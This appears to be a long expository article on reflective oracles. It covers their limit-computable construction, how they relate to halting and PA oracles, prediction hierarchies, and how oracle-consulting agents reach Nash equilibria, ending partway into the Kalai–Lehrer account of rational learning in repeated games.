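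The program then checks whether the table is self-consistent. For each query (M, p) in the table, the entry must be 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. This check takes finite time because it runs only k machines for k steps each.

The liar machine asks about its own output at threshold 1/2 and does the opposite of the answer. If the table gives this query the value v and k steps are enough for the machine to finish, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − v − 2^-k. When v is less than 1/2 − 2^-k, this probability is greater than 1/2, so the entry would have to be 1, which it isn't. The check therefore rejects these values, and it rejects values above 1/2 + 2^-k for the same reason. With k = 3, only 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8 pass. With k = 10, every value that passes is within a thousandth of 1/2.

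A table with k + 1 queries extends a table with k queries if no entry they share differs by more than 2^-(k+1), so later changes to an entry add up to at most 2^-k. The tables form a tree, which the program searches depth first. From a table that passes the check, it moves to an extension that also passes. If there is none, it backs up and tries another table.

The program has to back up because the check at level k covers only k steps. Suppose an early query has threshold 1/2 and concerns a machine that ignores the oracle, works for a million steps and outputs 1. Until k reaches a million, a table that gives this query the entry 0 can pass. After that the entry has to be 1, and extending the table cannot move the entry all the way from 0 to 1. The program must go back to the level where the query first entered the table and redo everything it built on the wrong answer.

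The search never runs out of tables. The fixed-point proof of Fallenstein and colleagues shows that a reflective oracle exists. Rounding its answers to the nearest multiple of 2^-k at each level gives an endless chain of tables that all pass the check, each extending the one before. The program abandons a table only after ruling out every table that extends it, which can't happen if an endless chain starts there. Each level has finitely many tables, so the program's choice at the first level eventually stops changing, then its choice at the second, and so on.

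The settled tables converge to a reflective oracle. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p when run with the limiting oracle. Its probability of outputting 1 with the settled tables rises towards the same value, so it exceeds p at some level, and the check forces the entry to be 1 from that level on. The argument for output 0 is the same.

Leike and colleagues describe this as a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist. The program is explicit, but the argument that its search never fails starts from the oracle given by the non-constructive proof. Wyeth and colleagues adapted the search to step oracles and to any finite alphabet by making the check stricter. For each machine and symbol, the answers must not rise as the threshold rises, and at most one threshold may have an entry other than 0 or 1. The cutoffs for the different symbols must also be able to sum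 to exactly 1.

Since this oracle is limit-computable, a halting oracle is enough to compute its answer probabilities to any precision.

### Why it cannot decide halting

Leike and colleagues prove that no single method of using a reflective oracle to determine whether machines halt works with every such oracle, even though a reflective oracle gives definite answers about what machines output.

Suppose such a method existed. It would be a machine T that takes any program as input and, whichever reflective oracle T uses, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if the program halts and below 1/2 if it doesn't. Let O be the limit-computable oracle. Asking O whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 on a given program then settles with certainty whether that program halts. A machine that can settle halting questions can also compute O's answer probabilities to any precision by trying successive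 stages K.

We can now build a machine L that computes, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers 1 to the query (L, 1/2). L outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. L is deterministic, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, and O must answer the query with certainty. The probability that O answers 1 is therefore exactly 0 or 1, and L's estimate, which is off by at most 1/3, falls on the same side of 1/2. So L outputs the opposite of O's answer, which contradicts the assumption that O is reflective.

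Unlike the ordinary liar machine, which receives only samples of the oracle's answers, L would work out the probability behind them.

A similar argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable. If a program could compute an oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3, L could run that program and do the opposite, without having to solve any halting questions. Therefore, no program can compute a limit on how long the tree search takes to settle, because such a limit would make the resulting oracle computable.

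Some reflective oracles do decide halting, however. The agreeing machines copy the oracle's answers about themselves, so a reflective oracle may give them any combination of zeros and ones. One such oracle answers 1 for the nth agreeing machine if the nth ordinary program halts, and 0 if it doesn't. A machine with that oracle can look up whether any given ordinary program halts. By the proof above, such an oracle can't be limit-computable.

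### Guessing consistently about programs that may not halt

Every reflective oracle can solve the consistent guessing problem, which Scott Aaronson named. The problem concerns programs that return true or false if they halt. A solver must answer true or false for every such program, and the answer must match the program's output whenever the program halts. No ordinary program can do this, by the diagonal argument. A reflective oracle's answer at threshold 1/2 is right for every program that halts. For the others it may be random, so a machine using the oracle should record the first answer it gets for each program and reuse it.

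In *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* (2024), Jessica Taylor proves that no machine can reliably solve the halting problem when its only help is a consistent guesser. She considers whether a given machine M halts no matter which consistent guesser it consults. She uses logical axioms to describe M's run step by step, with a true-or-false variable for each of the guesser's answers. Further axioms fix the answers about programs that halt. M halts with every consistent guesser exactly when the axioms prove that it halts. A program can search for such a proof, so a halting oracle can answer the question by deciding whether the search halts.

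No method can turn every consistent guesser into a halting oracle. If one could, any machine that uses a halting oracle could use a guesser instead. A halting oracle could then decide whether machines equipped with halting oracles halt, which the diagonal argument rules out.

Computability theorists already called oracles with this power PA oracles, as a reader points out in a comment under Taylor's post. The name comes from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The survey *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* defines PA oracles by a version of consistent guessing and notes that they are equivalent to complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic. Every oracle that can solve the halting problem is a PA oracle, but some PA oracles can't solve it.

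According to *Bad oracles in higher computability and randomness* (2019), PA oracles also have exactly the power needed to find a member of any non-empty "effectively closed" set, meaning a set for which a program can eventually rule out each non-member. The endless chains in Leike and colleagues' search tree form such a set, since the finite check eventually rejects every other chain. A PA oracle is therefore enough to compute the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle. Conversely, anyone who can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities can guess consistently by rounding them at 1/2. So computing some reflective oracle is exactly as hard as consistent guessing.

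The same commenter adds that some reflective oracles are "low", meaning that the halting problem for machines with such an oracle is no harder than the halting problem for ordinary machines. Lowness is a stronger property than limit-computability, and the existence of low reflective oracles follows from a standard result, the low basis theorem.

### The ladder of predictors

The position of reflective oracles matters most for prediction. Suppose a predictor and a class of hypotheses each assign probabilities to the next bit, based on the bits so far. The predictor dominates the class if, for each hypothesis, it assigns every finite sequence of bits at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the hypothesis assigns. The evidence can then favour a hypothesis over the predictor by at most a fixed factor, however much data arrives.

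No computable predictor dominates all the computable hypotheses. Given a computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives probability at most 0.6. (One of the two bits always has probability at most 0.5, and the extra 0.1 allows for errors in estimating it.) The predictor gives the first n bits a probability of at most 0.6^n, which shrinks towards zero, while the hypothesis that predicts this sequence gives them probability 1.

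Solomonoff induction, the standard theory of an ideal predictor, avoids this by enlarging the class to include lower semicomputable semimeasures. Unlike the computable distributions, a program can list all of these, and the enlarged class has a dominant member. But Kusum points out that this member's probabilities for the next bit are in general only limit-computable. Each is a ratio of two lower semicomputable numbers, so an estimate rises when the numerator grows and falls when the denominator does.

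A halting oracle makes these probabilities computable. But machines with a halting oracle form a larger class of hypotheses, and computing the best predictor for that class requires the next oracle up in the endless hierarchy of halting oracles. Kusum notes that the same thing happens with every deterministic oracle.

A reflective oracle makes the ladder unnecessary. For a fixed reflective oracle O, the completed distributions of all machines that consult O form a class. A program can list these machines, and a machine with access to O can compute all the resulting probabilities. A suitable mixture of all these distributions is also in the class and dominates the other members.

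The sequence that defeats a computable predictor does not defeat this one. An opponent with the same oracle can query it at each step about whether the predictor's probability for a 1 is above or below one half, then output the opposite of the answer. Whenever that probability isn't exactly one half, the opponent's next bit is certain, and the predictor gives it a probability below one half. But the opponent's rule is also a hypothesis in the class. If the predictor always assigns at least a fraction c of the probability that this rule assigns, the expected number of steps where the predictor's probability isn't one half is at most log₂(1/c), which is ten when c = 1/1024. At all other steps, the oracle's answer may be random.

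Kusum also constructs a dominant predictor whose probabilities contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class, which dominance alone doesn't guarantee for arbitrary distributions. The construction changes the original predictor only after the histories 0, 10, 110 and so on, no two of which can begin the same sequence. It matches each pair of a hypothesis and a history to a different entry in this list. After that entry, the new predictor predicts a 1 with probability 1/3 + p/3, where p is the probability that the hypothesis gives to a 1 after its paired history. Multiplying by three and subtracting one recovers p. The new predictor still assigns every string at least a third of its original probability, so it remains dominant. Kusum leaves open whether the original predictor already had the property.

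### How much depends on the choice of oracle

With the limit-computable oracle, the reflective class contains every computable distribution and some others, and all its members have limit-computable probabilities for the next symbol. The class therefore lies between the levels Δ₁ (computable problems) and Δ₂ (limit-computable problems) of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the logical complexity of their definitions. The fixed-point proof gave no reason to expect the class to be anywhere near ordinary computation, and Wyeth and colleagues remark that the completed distributions might not have fitted into the hierarchy at all.

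The class does not contain every distribution at the upper level. A halting oracle can compute the dominant predictor's probabilities and use them to generate a sequence whose first n bits have probability at most 0.6^n under that predictor. The distribution that gives this sequence probability 1 is limit-computable, but it isn't in the class because the predictor doesn't dominate it.

Other oracles lead to very different classes. Wyeth and colleagues show that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. Their proof uses a machine that never halts on any input. The definition allows an oracle to fill in this machine's missing probabilities in any way, so its answers about the machine can be chosen to reproduce the given distribution. By the existence theorem, these answers extend to a full reflective oracle. No single oracle works for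 every distribution, since there are only countably many machines and uncountably many distributions.

For each computable distribution, there is a single machine that produces it with any reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other distribution is computable with every reflective oracle. The connection with PA oracles suggests that none is. For any undecidable set of numbers, there is a PA oracle that can't decide the set but can compute the answers of some reflective oracle.

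### Oracles for programs with a time limit

All these oracles are uncomputable because they have to answer questions about machines that may run for any length of time. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, an exploratory post, looks for computable versions that only have to be right about machines that finish quickly.

An oracle required to answer correctly only about machines that run in polynomial time would still have to be right about every computation that ever halts, because these machines can pass work on through the oracle. A machine runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of n, a number it receives as input. Suppose a machine simulates some computation for n steps. If the computation finishes, the machine outputs the result. If not, it asks the oracle what the machine itself would output on the input 2^n, and outputs the answer. Starting from n =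 10, the next simulation has 1,024 steps and the one after that has 2^1024. Writing down 2^n takes only about n steps, so the machine stays within its time limit on every input.

The post solves this by limiting the whole chain of computations. A computation that starts with a given bound on running time and query length can't pass a larger bound to the computations it asks about. Only finitely many queries then matter, and the post argues that they have a consistent set of answers, which makes the oracle computable.

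The post sketches two results about what machines with such an oracle can do. One is that they can solve any problem that an ordinary machine can solve with a comparable amount of memory, even if the ordinary machine takes far longer. They do this by splitting the work across a chain of machines. Each machine carries out a few steps, then asks the oracle what a machine starting from the resulting state would output.

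They can also solve problems for which a correct solution is quick to check but may be hard to find. A machine picks a random candidate solution and checks it, and the oracle compares the machine's probability of success with a threshold. The threshold must be above zero and below the probability of picking any single candidate, because the oracle could give either answer if the probability of success equaled the threshold.

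These results are preliminary, and the author reports spending about two hours on them. One commenter found the proof of the memory result unclear and the existence argument not yet rigorous, but expected the existence argument to work. The post does not give an upper bound on what such oracles can compute.

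## How agents that consult the oracle come to play Nash equilibria

A reflective oracle answers questions about what machines output, but a player in a game needs to know which action to take. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore build a machine whose output probability depends on which of two actions is better. The player can then choose by querying the oracle once about that machine.

### An agent that asks one question

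The world program W is a probabilistic oracle machine that simulates everything relevant, including the agent, and returns a description of what happened. The agent is a machine A, which W runs when the agent acts. If the agent is unsure about the laws of physics or the state of the world, W first picks a hypothesis at random, using the agent's probabilities, and then simulates the world it describes. The setup assumes that a machine with the agent's oracle can simulate every world the agent thinks possible.

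In the simplest example, W returns $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if A outputs 1. To choose well, the agent has to compare the results of both actions, although it will take only one. A second program, C(a), returns what would happen if the agent took action a. If the agent is a robot, C(a) runs the same simulation as W but replaces the signal from the robot's decision-making component with the value a. The two programs return the same result for the action the agent actually takes, so W() = C(A()).

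The agent also has a utility function, a finite table that assigns each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. It could try to estimate the expected utility of each action by running C(0) and C(1) many times. But the simulated world may contain other agents doing the same thing, and then the simulations would never end. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a machine E that works as follows:

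1. Run C(1) once and look up the utility of the outcome, u(1).
2. Run C(0) once and look up the utility of the outcome, u(0).
3. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2. Output 1 on heads and 0 on tails.

The difference u(1) − u(0) lies between −1 and 1, so (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2 is always a valid probability. A single run of E reveals little because it samples each outcome only once, but E's overall probability of outputting 1 is the average of this expression over everything random in the world, so it equals the same expression with expected utilities in place of u(1) and u(0). This probability is above 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected utility, below 1/2 if action 0 does, and exactly 1/2 if they tie.

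The agent's program is therefore A = O(E, 1/2). The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above or below one half, and uses the answer as its action. In the example, let $20 have utility 1 and $15 have utility 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions tie, the oracle may answer either way, but both actions are then optimal. Conversely, if the agent always takes a best action, the oracle's answers to this query meet the conditions for being reflective.

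With more than two actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then compares the winner with action 2, and so on, so ten actions take nine oracle calls. Each winner is at least as good as every action compared so far, so the last winner is a best action. The procedure also allows any mixture of tied actions. For example, the oracle can make three tied actions equally likely by answering the first comparison with a fair coin and letting action 2 win the second with probability 1/3.

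### What makes the agent causal

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what the act would cause. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so an act can look good merely because it is a sign of something good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box, either alone or together with a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

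Fallenstein and colleagues' agent takes both boxes. Let action 1 be taking both, and suppose that the predictor in the world program predicts the agent's action by making the same oracle query as the agent. C(a) replaces the agent's action but does not change the predictor's oracle call, so taking both boxes always raises the expected payoff by a thousand dollars. If utility is proportional to money and the largest possible prize has utility 1, E outputs 1 with probability of about 0.5005. Because this is above one half, even if only barely, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty. The predictor gets the same answer, so the opaque box is empty and the agent leaves with a thousand dollars.

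Critics of causal decision theory think taking both boxes is the wrong choice, because agents who take one box end up richer. Defenders of the theory reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The oracle does not settle the dispute, because the causal reasoning is in C, which Fallenstein and colleagues take as given.

### Several agents in one world

The same construction works when the world contains several agents of this kind. The outcome is F(A₁(), A₂(), …), where F is a program that takes every player's action as input. Player 1's program C₁(a) computes F with player 1's action fixed at a and runs the other agents as usual. Player 1 uses the machine E₁, built from C₁ and player 1's utilities, and plays O(E₁, 1/2). The other players do the same with E₂, E₃ and so on.

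The machines refer to each other in a circle. E₁ runs the second agent, whose program contains the code of E₂, and E₂ runs the first agent, whose program contains the code of E₁. The recursion theorem allows such programs to exist. They don't loop forever, because an agent never runs the machine it asks the oracle about. It makes one oracle call and halts, so any world program can safely include it.

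Under a given oracle, each agent outputs 1 with a definite probability, so each has a mixed strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries. In this game, each player's payoff for a combination of actions is that player's expected utility of F's outcome.

Oracle calls are independent of one another, so when E₁ runs the other agents, the simulated agents act independently and with the same probabilities as the real ones. E₁ therefore outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 gives player 1 a strictly higher expected payoff against the others' actual strategies.

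Suppose the oracle is reflective on all the queries. If one action is strictly better for a player, the player takes it with probability 1. If the two actions tie, any probability is a best response. No player can gain by changing strategy, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, no player gives any probability to a strictly worse action. The oracle's answer is therefore certain in every case where the definition requires certainty, so the oracle is reflective on these queries.

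Every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs arises from some reflective oracle. To construct this oracle, we start with one that answers each player's query with that player's equilibrium probability. The existence theorem lets us make it reflective on all other queries without changing these answers. Because the answers describe an equilibrium, the oracle is also reflective on the players' queries.

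An agent doesn't need to know that its opponents are agents, and the same code would work against a biased coin. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies faces a simple program that shows heads 70% of the time. E₁ runs that program as part of the world and outputs 1 with probability 0.7, so player 1 shows heads.

### Matching pennies with numbers

Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails. A win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0. Player 1 wins if the coins match. Player 1 shows heads with probability p, and player 2 shows heads with probability q.

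Suppose Players 1 and 2 show heads with probabilities p and q. Player 1's expected utility is q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, and the same calculation shows that E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − p.

A reflective oracle's answers are then the players' ordinary best responses, so the only consistent values are again p = q = 1/2. The oracle must therefore answer both queries with a fair coin. Together, the two agents behave like the earlier liar machine, in that one copies and the other reverses.

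In some such games, the oracle answers 0 and 1 with unequal probabilities. Suppose that player 1 wins two dollars for matching on heads but still one for matching on tails, which we scale to 1 and 1/2 to keep utilities between 0 and 1. E₁ now outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q)/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75q + 0.25, which equals 1/2 when q = 1/3. Player 2's payoffs haven't changed, so p is still 1/2. The oracle must therefore answer 1 to player 2's query with probability 1/3, although both queries have threshold 1/2. As usual in a mixed equilibrium, raising player 1's prize has changed only player 2's behaviour.

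### The oracle selects the equilibrium

Matching pennies has one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle leads to the same play. Different oracles can lead to different play in HiLo, a coordination game discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two players each choose high or low. Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ.

Let 1 stand for high, and halve the payoffs so that they fit between 0 and 1. E₁ outputs 1 with probability 0.75q + 0.25, the same formula as in the modified matching pennies, and E₂ outputs 1 with probability 0.75p + 0.25. Each player must choose high if the other does so with probability above 1/3, must choose low if the probability is below 1/3, and may do anything at exactly 1/3. Three kinds of oracle satisfy this:

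| Oracle's answer to both queries | Play | Each player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Both choose high | 2 |
| Always 0 | Both choose low | 1 |
| 1 with probability 1/3 | Each chooses high a third of the time | 2/3 |

The game and the agents' programs are the same in all three rows, and only the oracle differs. Both players would prefer the first row, but an agent consulting an oracle that always answers 0 has no reason to choose high, since its opponent is certain to choose low. A single oracle can even produce different outcomes in two copies of the game. If a second pair of agents has the same code plus one useless instruction, its queries are about different machines from the first pair's, so the oracle may answer 1 to one pair and 0 to the other.

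An agent can't pick the better equilibrium by reasoning harder, because it makes only one comparison, between the expected payoffs of its actions. The oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't restrict which one that is.

Players who make identical queries to the oracle can reach fewer equilibria. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a problem due to Reed Richter in which two partners each choose between a first and a second option. Both get 100 if they choose differently, 10 if both choose the first, and −1000 if both choose the second. The game has two equilibria where the partners choose differently, and a reflective oracle can lead to either one if their queries are different. But because the game is symmetric, both partners can run the same machine E, which models the other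 partner by querying the oracle about E itself. The oracle must then give both partners the same probabilities. The only equilibrium left is the one where each chooses the first option with probability of about 0.924, for an average payoff of 16.8. The result that each equilibrium can be produced by some oracle therefore depends on the players making distinct queries.

### Changing the oracle to change the equilibrium

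Some Nash equilibria are implausible. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose action 1, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing action 0 is an equilibrium because neither can gain by switching alone, even though choosing action 1 can never hurt a player and may help. E₁ outputs 1 with probability (q + 1)/2, where q is the probability that the other player chooses action 1. When q = 0, this is exactly 1/2, and the tie allows the oracle to answer 0.

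Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring an equilibrium to survive when every player has a small chance of acting at random, a condition called trembling-hand perfection. According to the *MIRIx Stanford report*, six people at a May 2015 workshop, including Jessica Taylor, found that this condition extends easily to reflective oracles. They add a little noise to every oracle call, find a reflective oracle for the noisy machines, and take the limit as the noise shrinks to zero. In the example, noise keeps q above zero, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and the oracle must answer 1. Noise doesn't rule out the low equilibrium in HiLo, because a player whose opponent almost always chooses low still does better by choosing low.

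The workshop also considered an oracle whose answers are correlated. A complete list of deterministic answers is drawn at random before play, and every machine consults the same list. The reflection conditions stay almost the same, but play only has to satisfy a condition weaker than Nash equilibrium, called "joint Nash equilibrium" in the report. Each action a player might take must be a best response to the other players' joint behaviour, ignoring any correlation between that behaviour and the player's own action.

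Matching pennies shows how much weaker this standard is. Suppose the list gives both players heads half the time and both players tails the other half. Each player's opponent shows heads with probability one half, so every action is a best response by this standard. But the coins always match, so player 1 always wins. The guarantee that agents play an ordinary Nash equilibrium therefore depends on their oracle calls being independent.

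### From queries back to games

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, turning a finite set of queries into a game whose equilibria give reflective answers. The set must be closed, meaning that the machines its queries are about make only queries that are also in the set, and there must be a limit B on the number of oracle calls each machine makes. Both conditions must hold whatever the oracle answers.

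The game has one main player for each query, and that player's probability of choosing action 1 serves as the oracle's probability of answering 1. For a query (M, p), action 0 always has a payoff of p, and action 1 should have an expected payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. The main player then chooses 1 for certain if that probability is above p and 0 for certain if it is below, just as a reflective oracle must answer.

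A difficulty arises when a machine queries the oracle about itself. The liar machine outputs 1 − O(M, 1/2), so its output depends on the probability x that the main player plays action 1. Action 1 should therefore have an expected payoff of 1 − x. This requires an independent sample of the main player's behaviour, which a second player, the copy, provides. If the payoff were instead 1 minus the main player's own action, action 1 would always yield 0. With the copy, action 1 yields 1 if the copy plays 0, and 0 if the copy plays 1. If the copy plays 1 with probability x, the expected payoff is 1 − x, and the main player is willing to randomize only if x = 1/2.

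A third, auxiliary player forces the copy to imitate the main player. The copy gets 1 if its action matches the auxiliary player's. The auxiliary player gets 1 if its action matches the main player's and the copy's does not. Let x and y be the probabilities that the main player and the copy, respectively, play 1. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is (1 − x)y from action 0 and x(1 − y) from action 1. If y > x, action 0 is strictly better, so the auxiliary player chooses it and the copy's best response is also 0. Then y = 0, which contradicts y > x. If y < x, the auxiliary player chooses 1, the copy does the same, and y = 1, which contradicts y < x. Therefore y = x at any equilibrium.

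A machine that makes several calls needs several independent samples, so each main player gets B copies, each with its own auxiliary player. For n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players with two actions each. For example, a machine might ask the oracle twice whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 1/2, and output 1 only if both answers are 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability x². The resulting five-player game has equilibria at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The third equilibrium is irrational even though every payoff is 0, 1/2 or 1, so an algorithm that writes probabilities as fractions can only approximate it.

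### What finding the answers costs

By Nash's theorem, every such game has an equilibrium, so this construction is a more elementary proof that reflective oracles exist for these limited sets of queries. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can also be used to find such an oracle. Agents in a game with fixed payoffs need only such a limited set. In matching pennies, they make two queries, and each query's machine calls the oracle only about the other player's query, so two numbers are enough to run the game without any uncomputable device.

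Even a finite set of queries can require a lot of computation. Ten queries about machines that each make three calls lead to a game with 70 players, and its full payoff table would have 2^70 cells, more than a billion trillion. The payoffs follow short rules, so nobody needs to write out the table, but an algorithm must still search for an equilibrium.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems where a solution always exists, but the standard proof that one exists amounts to following a path through a graph that may be exponentially large. A fast general method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and this remains true for approximate equilibria and for two-player games. Although the oracle model counts getting an answer as one step for a player, a reflective oracle does not make the search easier, because finding suitable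 answers to the players' queries is the same problem as finding an equilibrium of their game.

### Ratifiable choices

Philosophers had already used causal decision theory to explain mixed equilibria. Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational act should be ratifiable, which Skyrms (1990) explains informally in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* as being optimal if chosen. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their reflection conditions with a version by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard called self-ratification, in which an agent supposes it will take an action, updates its beliefs on that supposition, and checks whether the action still has the best causal consequences. In matching pennies against a good predictor, deciding on heads is evidence that the opponent will show tails, so heads no longer looks best. Tails fails in the same way, and only tossing a fair coin passes the test.

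In Harper's example, a traveller can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death is very good at predicting the traveller and has already chosen one of the two cities to wait in. Whichever city the traveller chooses, the choice is evidence that the other would be safer. We can write this as a world program in which Death chooses a city by putting the traveller's query to the oracle, so if the traveller stays in Damascus with probability x, Death waits there with probability x. Staying is safe with probability 1 − x and leaving is safe with probability x, so E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. This is the liar paradox again, and the only consistent value is x = 1/2.

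Harper has to assume that Death can predict which mixed strategy the traveller chooses but not how the coin will land. In the oracle version, this follows because oracle calls are independent.

Harper also draws on Skyrms's work on deliberation to describe how a reasoner might reach the mixture. The traveller leans towards Damascus with probability 0.6, concludes that Death is probably there, leans back towards Aleppo, and eventually gets stuck at one half. Harper suggests that this process would turn an ideal deliberator into a chance device. The oracle agent instead receives an answer whose probabilities are already at the fixed point, and it never updates on its own choice. The reflection conditions apply to all the machines together, while ratifiability is a test that one agent applies to its own options.

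### What players must know

A second tradition concerns what players would have to believe for their play to be an equilibrium. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) first observe that if every player is rational and knows their own payoffs and the others' strategies, then the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, even if no player knows that the others are rational.

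Oracle agents meet these conditions. Each one maximizes expected utility, has its own payoffs in its code, and runs machines that behave as its opponents do. Their mixed strategies use real randomness, which the oracle supplies. Aumann and Brandenburger mainly study the other interpretation, in which a mixed strategy's probabilities describe what others expect the player to do. For two players, they prove that these expectations form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's expectations.

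Three or more players need stronger conditions. They must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Their expectations must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows what can go wrong without these conditions. A player called Rowena always gets a payoff of 1 from Down, but gets 1 from Up only if the choices of the other two players, Colin and Matt, fit together. It is common knowledge that everyone expects each of the others to split evenly between two actions. But when Rowena plays Up, she believes that Colin's and Matt's choices are certain to fit, which makes Up rational. The three even splits are not an equilibrium, because if Colin and Matt chose independently, their choices would fit only half the time and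 Rowena would do better with Down.

Agents that share a reflective oracle cannot end up in Rowena's position. They all base their predictions of Colin on the same probabilities, and Colin's and Matt's choices are independent because they come from separate oracle calls. The oracle thus replaces the common prior and common knowledge assumed in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem.

### Is equilibrium simply built in?

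The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a standing criticism of results like Aumann and Brandenburger's. These results assume that players have correct beliefs about one another, but the players choose without seeing what the others do, so it is unclear where correct beliefs would come from. Shared history or culture may supply them in some cases. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics about how customers bargain, although they do not want to rely too heavily on this example.

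The criticism applies more strongly to reflective oracles. Requiring the oracle to be reflective on the players' queries is equivalent to requiring that they play a Nash equilibrium, so one could say that the theorem restates its assumption. The proof that such oracles exist even uses the same family of fixed-point theorems as the proof that equilibria exist. On this view, the agents get the equilibrium from an oracle that already contains it, rather than by reasoning their way to it.

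A reflective oracle makes the agents' beliefs correct, but it does not produce equilibrium by itself. Its definition mentions no players, payoffs or best responses. It requires only correct answers about what machines output, including machines that play no game. The agents maximize because their own code tells them to. An agent that played 1 − O(E, 1/2) would take the worse action whenever the two actions had different expected payoffs, and a reflective oracle would correctly predict that too. Equilibrium follows only when agents also choose best responses to their correct predictions, as in Aumann and Brandenburger's first observation.

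Fallenstein and colleagues show that perfect prediction of this sort is possible for machines inside the world they predict. The agent treats the other players like any other part of its environment, since they are just code in a world program. This is progress, but the result leaves open how agents without an oracle could come to predict each other correctly, and why they should reach one equilibrium rather than another.

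Each agent still singles itself out from the other players in its world, because to write C(a) it must know which part of the world program is its own decision and what would count as changing it. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent has this model of itself.

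## The grain of truth problem: learning to predict an unknown opponent

The agents in the previous section could predict their opponents because each had the others' programs. A player without that information can only learn from watching what an opponent does. One round is too short for this, so the theory of learning in games is about repeated games between the same players.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

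*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which Bayesian players learn to predict each other and eventually play almost as they would in an equilibrium.

The players repeat one fixed game, with finitely many actions, once per period forever. After each period, everyone sees what everyone did (perfect monitoring). Each player maximizes the expected sum of payoffs, where a payoff k periods ahead counts δ^k times as much as one today. The discount factor δ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a patient player has a δ close to 1. Players know their own payoffs, but they need not know anyone else's or assume that the others are rational.

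Before play starts, each player has a prior over the other players' strategies, which treats different opponents' choices of strategy as independent. By a theorem of Harold Kuhn's, a single strategy can replace the prior about one opponent without changing the player's predictions. For example, a player who gives equal probability to "always heads" and "always tails" makes the same predictions as one who is sure that the opponent will toss a coin once and repeat the result forever. A player's beliefs and own strategy therefore together assign a probability to every set of infinite histories.

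The theorem has two conditions:

- Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's own beliefs.
- Each player's beliefs satisfy absolute continuity, which means that every set of infinite histories with positive probability under the actual strategies also has positive probability under the beliefs.

For any ε greater than zero, the theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, there is a time after which play is always ε-like that of some ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is an ε-best response to the others. "ε-like" means that the players' strategies and the equilibrium strategies give nearly the same probabilities to future histories. Specifically, outside a set of histories that has probability below ε under both, the probability of any event under one is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its probability under the other.

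This comparison covers the whole infinite future, but not what the players would do after histories that never occur. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach or how long they take.

The simplest way to satisfy absolute continuity is for each player's prior to give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer call this a grain of truth.

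### How learning leads to equilibrium

The first half of the proof shows that a player's beliefs merge with the truth. Suppose a player gives a prior probability of 1/1000 to the opponent's actual strategy. As with the dominant predictors described earlier, this limits the total error of the player's forecasts. If we measure each forecast's error by relative entropy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the expected errors add up to at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. In a game with two actions, a forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to this total. The player can therefore expect to make at most about 345 such forecasts, however long the game lasts.

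Under absolute continuity alone there may be no such limit, but the player's beliefs still merge with the truth. With probability 1, the ratio of the true probability of the history so far to the probability the player gave it converges to a positive number. Once this ratio has almost stopped changing, new moves no longer distinguish the player's beliefs from the truth, so the player's predictions must be nearly correct. Kalai and Lehrer's version of this result generalizes a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

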